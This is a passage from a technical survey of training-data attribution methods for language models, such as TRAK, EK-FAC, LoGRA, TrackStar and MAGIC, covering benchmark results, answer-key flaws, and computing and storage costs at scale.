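**Repetition.** On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC influence functions' recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Methods that retrieve repeated evidence badly might still estimate the effects of single removals well, because exact leave-one-out scores can also be close to zero for redundant examples. The comparison also varies how often the model read each document. Every run had about 1,000 training steps, so the model read each document 200 times in the smallest dataset and four times in the largest.

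**Distractors.** For the function task, Yu and colleagues added one short distractor for every real document. Each one copies the form of a query but gives the same answer for a different function. For the query "The output of f2(67) is", a distractor might be "The output of g2(15) is v2". TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. Its factor 1 − p was roughly 20 times as large for the distractors, because the model had memorised the real documents but fitted the distractors poorly.

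Yu and colleagues then broke the document scores down into scores for single tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution. They made two changes to the scoring:

1. Use the gradient of the log-odds instead of the gradient of the loss, so that tokens the model predicts confidently keep their weight.
2. Score each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens.

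To see how the second change helps, suppose a real document has 240 tokens, five of which score 10 and the rest 0. A distractor has 12 tokens, one of which scores 5 and the rest 0. The distractor scores higher when we average over all tokens, with 0.42 against 0.21. If we average over only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each, the real document scores 5 and the distractor 0.5.

The table shows recall before and after both changes, averaged over datasets with different numbers of documents per fact.

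| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| Representation similarity | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On the function task without distractors, log-odds gradients alone raised the dot product's recall to 0.99. With distractors they raised it to only 0.05, because averaging over all tokens favours very short documents. Summing the token scores instead raised recall to 0.85. Much of top-token scoring's benefit with distractors may therefore come from removing this bias.

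BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, identified the responsible documents almost perfectly. Each function's name appears in the query and in every document that defines the function, and the sorting rules also share distinctive words with their queries. Because every fact was fictitious, the model could not have known it beforehand, but word matching could still find the documents.

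### Removing a property from the corpus

In these tests, researchers add new facts to a model that has already been trained. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, instead trained language models from scratch and isolated properties that occur naturally in the training text. The models follow the GPT-2 design, with up to 356 million parameters. The procedure has three steps:

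1. Find and remove every training sentence that contains the property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what remains. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Score sentences from the full corpus for these queries, and check whether the top ten contain the property.

The second step checks that the model learned the property from the removed sentences. Without it, a method could score well by finding sentences that resemble the query but had no effect on the model.

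For grammar, each query is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. They compared three methods based on cosines of compressed gradients: TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim, which makes no correction for curvature. To limit the computation, they scored a sample of about five million sentences. The table gives precision among the ten highest-scoring sentences for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.

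| Correct and incorrect sentence | Queries kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

BM25 scored 100% on the "himself" pattern. It did about as well as K-FAC on the "which" questions and worse than the best attribution method on the other two. The perfect score is less impressive because Sindlinger and colleagues built the answer key for that pattern by searching for the pronouns, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so a word search finds exactly what the key contains.

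The answer keys also contain errors. In a sample checked by hand, only 62% of the sentences the filter picked out as "which" questions had that pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did. For the "there" pattern, 93% of the sentences it picked out were correct, and it missed 22%. Removing the "there" sentences lowered the model's accuracy only from 98.1% to 91.3%, so the highest precision in the table comes from the few queries that the removal affected.

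Many of the sentences counted as misses were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to the subject. For the "anymore" pattern, some top-ranked sentences contained only a negation or only a word like "anymore". Across the four patterns, 79% to 99% of K-FAC's hits contained the same key word or construction as the query, such as the same pronoun, rather than a different one that fit the pattern.

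Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" on the Common Corpus model and on a second model trained on Wikipedia. They removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one name unless that name was too common. Precision among the top ten was at most 35% for Common Corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, and K-FAC was nearly as good.

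BM25 did worse, partly because of the subtraction. If the correct sentence is "Paris is in France" and the incorrect one is "Paris is in Germany", the word "Paris" cancels out and any mention of France raises an example's BM25 score. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 improved substantially.

Only 19% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. In an overlapping category, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. Other top-ranked sentences expressed the right relation for the wrong place, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" with neither name.

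Only sentences that mentioned both names counted as hits, but the filter had also removed many sentences that mentioned only one. The low precision therefore understates how often K-FAC found text whose removal may have contributed to the model forgetting the fact.

Chance may also have affected which facts entered the test. The full Wikipedia model knew 261 facts that the filtered model did not, but the filtered model knew 158 that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw", for instance, could help a model answer "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital. Each model was trained only once, with its data in a different order, which could have led either model to gain or lose some correct answers. So some of the 261 facts may not have depended on the removed sentences.

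Precision was usually higher for queries that the full model had learned from the removed text than for those it had not learned, although the difference was small for the "himself" and "which" patterns. This also supports the scores, because there would be less reason to expect a difference if the methods measured only resemblance to the query.

### What planted cases leave out

The test is possible because a planted fact has a short list of sources. Ordinary facts often have indirect support too. Akyürek and colleagues note that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu, but their annotations mostly cover direct statements. In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the full model answered correctly on 659 of the facts tested, and the filtered model still answered correctly on 398 of those. Tests that keep only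 the facts a model can no longer answer after filtering therefore leave out the facts with the most widely scattered support, which are probably the hardest to trace.

Planting facts can also change the model greatly. After Yu and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-4B the invented functions, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% to 31.5%, or to 19.7% with distractors. A method that works on a small set of heavily repeated documents in such a model may work less well when a fact appears a few times among billions of sentences.

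Success at tracing facts doesn't guarantee success at other tasks either. In DATE-LM, the cosine of gradients was among the best methods for finding the passages with swapped names. But when Jiao and colleagues used it to choose fine-tuning data for three benchmarks, the resulting models scored slightly lower on all three than models fine-tuned on randomly chosen data.

The answer key can be wrong about which examples influenced the model, even when every entry states the fact. Yu and colleagues tested this with a smaller mT5 model on the Wikipedia facts that Akyürek and colleagues had assembled. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning, removed training examples and fine-tuned the original model again. With no examples removed, retrained models got about 86% of the 50 facts right. The table shows how far accuracy fell after removing 11,522 examples, the number annotated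 as stating one of the facts.

| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK's choice | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK's choice, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC's choice | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC's choice, log-odds and top tokens | 28% | 46 |

BM25 is by far the best method here at finding the examples known to be responsible, but removing the examples it picks has less effect than removing those picked by EK-FAC or the log-odds version of TRAK. Park and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast between BM25 and TRAK. The log-odds gradients helped every method that Yu and colleagues tested. Top-token scoring made little difference, although it did matter in their own benchmark.

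Removing the examples that EK-FAC chose also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on facts outside the 50 that had the same kinds of relation, such as other birthplaces. Some of these examples had probably taught the model how to answer a type of question. Choosing such examples would count as a mistake under an answer key made up only of statements of single facts.

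## Computing time, memory and scale

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The least demanding run one forward pass on each example to compute its representation or loss. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass through the network. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that computing gradients for an image network took up to 10.9 times as long and 5.4 times as much memory as forward passes alone.

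The table shows what each method adds to the original training run. The third and fifth columns count work for each training example.

| Method | Extra training | Separate gradients | Curvature fitting | Forward passes alone | Main use of disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, datamodels | thousands of full runs or more | none | none | none | every model's outputs |
| EK-FAC influence functions | none | one per batch of queries | once | none | curvature estimate |
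| Projected gradients (LoGRA, TrackStar) | none | one, reused for all queries | once, on compressed gradients | none | a compressed gradient per example |
| TracIn | none | one per checkpoint | none | none | checkpoints |
| SOURCE | none | one per checkpoint | once per checkpoint | none | checkpoints |
| MAGIC | one pass back through training per query | within that pass | none | none | saved training states |
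| Loss covariance by sampling | hundreds or thousands of noisy steps | none | none | one per sampled model | a loss per example and sampled model |
| DAUNCE | 50 to 200 short runs | none | none | one per model | a loss per example and model |
| Representation similarity | none | none | none | one, reused for all queries | a vector per example |
| Training on the query | one short run per query | none | optional | one or two per query | almost nothing |

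### A million examples and a billion parameters

Suppose a model has a billion parameters and a million training examples. At two bytes per number, one gradient takes 2 GB and the full set takes 2 petabytes. A storage system that reads 5 GB a second would need more than four days to read the full set for each batch of queries. Projecting each gradient to 4,000 numbers cuts it to 8 KB, so the full set takes 8 GB and less than two seconds to read. Many methods keep a few thousand numbers for each layer, however, so a model with 100 layers would need about 800 GB.

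Projection saves storage, but it still requires computing every gradient once, which takes about as much work as one pass of training over the data. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that such a pass over a large language model's original training data often costs more than $1 million. The projection itself can also take a lot of memory. In their setting, an ordinary random projection would need an 8 TB matrix with 4 trillion entries.

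### Compressing the gradients

Like TrackStar, Choe and colleagues' method, LoGRA, uses two small matrices per layer instead of one huge one. It applies them to the layer's inputs and error signals before multiplying the results together, which gives a small grid of numbers for each layer without computing the full gradient.

Choe and colleagues compared LoGRA with EK-FAC on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, using one A100 GPU. EK-FAC recomputed the training gradients for every batch of queries, because each full gradient took 16 GB. It scored 12.2 pairs of query and training example per second. LoGRA read compressed gradients from disk and scored about 79,000 pairs per second, 6,500 times as many. These stored gradients took up 3.5 TB, compared with 89 GB for EK-FAC's curvature estimate.

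The factor of 6,500 leaves out the time to build the store. At the reported speeds, building it takes about 59 GPU-hours, and scoring 256 queries takes another two. Choe and colleagues estimate 11,300 GPU-hours for the same queries with EK-FAC, so the speedup for the first 256 queries is closer to 185-fold. The speedup grows as more queries use the same store.

Compression reduces accuracy. *LoRIF* measured this trade-off for GPT-2 small and about 233,000 blocks of Wikipedia text, using 487 queries.

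| Method | Storage (GiB) | Time for all queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| LoGRA, large store | 575 | 211 seconds | 0.312 |
| LoGRA, medium store | 144 | 56 seconds | 0.214 |
| LoGRA, small store | 36 | 16 seconds | 0.137 |
| LoRIF, large store | 511 | 287 seconds | 0.343 |
| LoRIF, medium store | 17 | 26 seconds | 0.207 |
| LoRIF, small store | 4 | 3 seconds | 0.139 |
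| Representation similarity | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds | 0.010 |

With the large store, LoGRA spent 96% of its query time loading gradients. LoRIF further shrinks each layer's compressed gradient, which is a grid of numbers, by approximating it as the product of two thin grids. At the extreme, these are a single column and a single row, so a 100 × 100 grid takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000. The space saved allows a larger projection, which improves accuracy more than storing each grid precisely does.

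*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) describes a method that stores only the sign of each compressed gradient value, plus one average size per layer. The values 3, −1, 2 and −2 become +, −, + and −, with an average size of 2. For a query with values 1, 0, 1 and 1, the true dot product is 3 and the estimate is 2. Such errors partly cancel over thousands of values, and one-bit storage fits 16 times as many values in the same space as two-byte storage. The method also chooses its projection from the training gradients instead of at random.

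On GPT-2, this method had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGRA, LoRIF and another compression method had with 1,536 KB. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it compressed each gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. Building the store took 0.247 seconds per example on one B200 GPU, or about 69 hours for a million examples. At that scale, Heo and colleagues could check only whether the rankings matched EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, settings that matched EK-FAC's top-ranked examples more closely tended to have a higher LDS, with a correlation of 0.95.

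### Sampling compared with EK-FAC

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares its sampling method with EK-FAC. On ResNet-9, with about 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was around five times faster. On the largest Pythia language models, sampling was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. The Pythia test used 2,000 sampled models to score only 400 training sequences against 18 queries.

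The reason for the crossover lies in how the costs grow. With d parameters, n training examples, q queries and S sampled models, the approximate costs are:

- sampling: S × (n + q) × d
- EK-FAC: n × q × d for scoring, plus the curvature fit

The computing time for part of the EK-FAC fit grows with the cube of each layer's width. Doubling every width roughly quadruples the number of parameters and the computation in a forward pass, but multiplies the time for this part of the fit by eight. EK-FAC must finish the fit before scoring anything, so the fit can take most of the computing time when there are few examples and queries. The Pythia test also scored individual tokens. Sampling gets the losses of all tokens from the same forward pass, while EK-FAC needs a separate scoring pass for each token.

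Scoring a full training set could reverse the result again. Sampling needed about 836,000 forward passes for the 400 sequences and 18 queries, and would need 2 billion for a million sequences. By the formula, EK-FAC would need 18 million gradient computations for whole-sequence scores, and its fit would take no more computation than before. Sampling can also require a long search for good settings, whereas EK-FAC worked well with its defaults. The speed test did not check accuracy, and on the much smaller Pythia-14M, sampling's LDS was only half of EK-FAC's.

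### Small models as stand-ins

Running attribution on a small model instead of a large one saves compute, but the results are useful only if both models respond to data in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (*Small-to-Large Generalization*, 2025) tested this by training language models of several sizes on ten datasets and comparing their losses on six test sets. The largest models had 760 million parameters. Models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute, yet their losses explained 99% of the variation in the largest models' losses on C4 and HellaSwag. The figure was 97% for LAMBADA and TriviaQA and 89% for the Pile, but only 65% for SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

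Small models that used 370 times less compute than the large ones also failed to agree with them on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A small model's accuracy did not reliably show whether it would be a useful stand-in for a large one. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best continuation of a text, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large models.

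These ten datasets differ far more than two training sets that differ by a few examples. To test scores for single examples, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on small image networks and used them to predict the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small network was 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller. But TRAK was not very accurate even when applied to the large network itself. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might behave differently. Such methods could lose more accuracy when applied to a small model instead.

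### Training on the query

The influence formula g_qᵀH⁻¹gₘ gives the same result if the query and the training example are swapped. Ko and colleagues therefore train the model briefly on the query and measure how much each training example's loss changes. This method computes gradients only for the query and runs only forward passes on the training examples.

In the three-point example, one step on Q with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the slope from 2 to 2.1. B's loss falls by 0.095, while A's rises by 0.105 and C's by 0.02. B ranks first and A last, as they do under leave-one-out. C's score is slightly negative because the model fits C exactly before the step, so any change in the slope raises its loss.

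Ko and colleagues measured both directions of influence by retraining. For logistic regression on three image datasets, the Pearson correlation between them was at least 0.96 for single examples, while the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. For a convolutional network, the effects of single examples were too noisy, so they compared 30 groups of training images and found Pearson correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. However, these groups are much easier to rank than ordinary single examples because their share of wrong labels ranged from 0% to 100%.

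Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a method called DABGO in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. It trains one copy of the model to lower the query's loss and another to raise it, then compares each training example's losses under the two copies. In the toy model, the copies have slopes of 2.1 and 1.9. A's loss is 0.2 higher under the first copy, B's is 0.2 lower, and C's is the same under both, so the error in C's score disappears. But DABGO ranks examples by the absolute difference, so A and B tie, and the ranking doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

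Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small language models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on literary texts. They took one training step on the 20 top-ranked passages and measured how much the query's probability changed in either direction.

| Method | Wikipedia | Literary texts |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 77% | 471% |
| BM25 | 68% | 104% |
| TrackStar | 10% | 61% |
| Random passages | 9% | 43% |

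BM25 did better than DABGO on Wikipedia when only the top passage was considered. Berdoz and colleagues also removed each method's top 20 to 100 literary passages and retrained the model. Removing DABGO's top passages raised the query's loss the most, but this test covered only four generated texts.

Training on the query requires another short training run and another pass over all the training data for each new query. For 1,000 queries and a million training examples, DABGO would need 2 billion forward passes, while LoGRA would need a million training gradients and could reuse them for later queries. Training on the query is therefore best suited to explaining a few predictions.

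### Sharing MAGIC's computation between queries

MAGIC also repeats its computation for every query. Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by treating the scores as a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example. A single backward pass through training can compute any weighted sum of the rows. Their method makes a limited number of these passes, then estimates each row as the closest combination of the computed sums. Each backward pass also requires a forward pass through training.

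Suppose the scores of three training examples are (1, 0, 2) for one query and (0, 3, 1) for another. A pass for both queries together gives their summed scores, (1, 3, 3). The multiple of this sum closest to the first query's scores is about (0.4, 1.1, 1.1). The second example appears to help the first query, although its true score is zero. More passes would reduce this mixing.

The next table gives the LDS for 500 queries when 1% of the training data is removed, using SPELL, the version designed to maximise the LDS.

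| Backward passes | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Language model on children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the passes gives more than a third of the exact method's LDS. A second version, MAGE, reconstructs the matrix more accurately. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was only 16%, but its LDS was 0.34. Reconstruction error depends mostly on queries with large scores, while the average LDS counts every query equally.

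### Scoring part of the data

Scoring only some of the training examples also saves computing time and storage. Choe and colleagues used a billion-token subset because they lacked storage for more, and they suggest that some of their matches were poor because the subset contained nothing similar to the query. If ten examples matter to a prediction, a random 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A sample is more useful for comparing kinds of data, such as code and news, because it will contain many examples of each.

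Researchers can instead use a text search to choose which examples to score. This keeps passages that share words with the query but can exclude influential ones that express the same idea differently. It also makes comparisons with BM25 harder to interpret, because the candidates were already selected by word overlap.

### Bergson and dattri-LLM

Two software libraries released in 2026 make these methods easier to use on language models. One of them, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), provides MAGIC, SOURCE, TrackStar, K-FAC and EK-FAC. Users can build a reusable store of gradients, or score examples as they pass through the model and save only the scores. The second option needs little disk space and no compression, but new queries require another pass over the data.

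Bergson also offers a faster way to run MAGIC, which works backwards through training and needs the model's state at every step. With a billion parameters and the AdamW optimizer, one state takes about 12 GB, so saving 10,000 of them would take 120 TB. MAGIC's original procedure saves only a few states and recomputes the rest. For N steps, it uses disk space proportional to log N and computation proportional to N log N. Bergson's alternative uses disk space proportional to √N and computation proportional to N. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 steps would need about 100 saved states instead of 14, but far less recomputation.

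Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, using 400 retrained models. The LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the compute budget allows, unless the user has many queries or lacks the training checkpoints. The Bergson library can also attribute behaviour that has no single correct text. The user generates several answers and has another model score how strongly each shows the behaviour, and Bergson weights the answers' gradients by those scores.

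In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) focus on speed and compatibility with existing training code. Their library can record gradients during training without changes to the training loop. It supports methods including TracIn, K-FAC, EK-FAC and one that follows AdamW's updates.

For each layer, the dattri-LLM library stores either the gradient or the inputs and error signals that produce it. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient of 16.8 million numbers. For a text of 512 tokens, the inputs and error signals contain only 4.2 million numbers, but beyond 2,048 tokens they take more space than the gradient. Both forms give exact results, so the choice affects only memory and computing time. On average, the library processed data 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative in each test.

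Liu and colleagues also removed single sequences from GPT-2's training data and repeated the same training run. The AdamW method's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects and took less time to compute than MAGIC's scores, which had a correlation of 0.833. This test used only 512 training sequences and one pass through them.

### The largest runs so far

The record for model size and the record for corpus size belong to different experiments.

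| Method | Model parameters | Data scored |
|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM (dot product, K-FAC, EK-FAC) | 110 billion | 512 sequences of 512 tokens |
| LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |
| TrackStar | 8 billion | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens |
| LoGRA | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens |
| MAGIC, in Bergson | 7 billion | 130 million fine-tuning tokens |

The 110-billion-parameter run fit in memory on four H200 GPUs, but it covered very little text. LoRIF scored 1,000 queries in 14 minutes from a 1.3 TiB store, though building the store first required a full gradient pass. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to score their model's whole pretraining corpus without first narrowing it by text search. That corpus is only about 1% of the size of the 15-trillion-token corpus used to train Llama 3 in 2024.

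Evidence of accuracy is much more limited at these sizes. *LoRIF* reports the LDS only for GPT-2 small and tests the 70-billion-parameter model using single training steps. For the MAGIC run, Quirke and colleagues retrained after removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. The loss on a set of biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after random removal. This tests the selected tokens as a group. Retraining checks take a lot of computing time even for research on a narrow question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for its retraining checks, equivalent to running one GPU for almost eight months.
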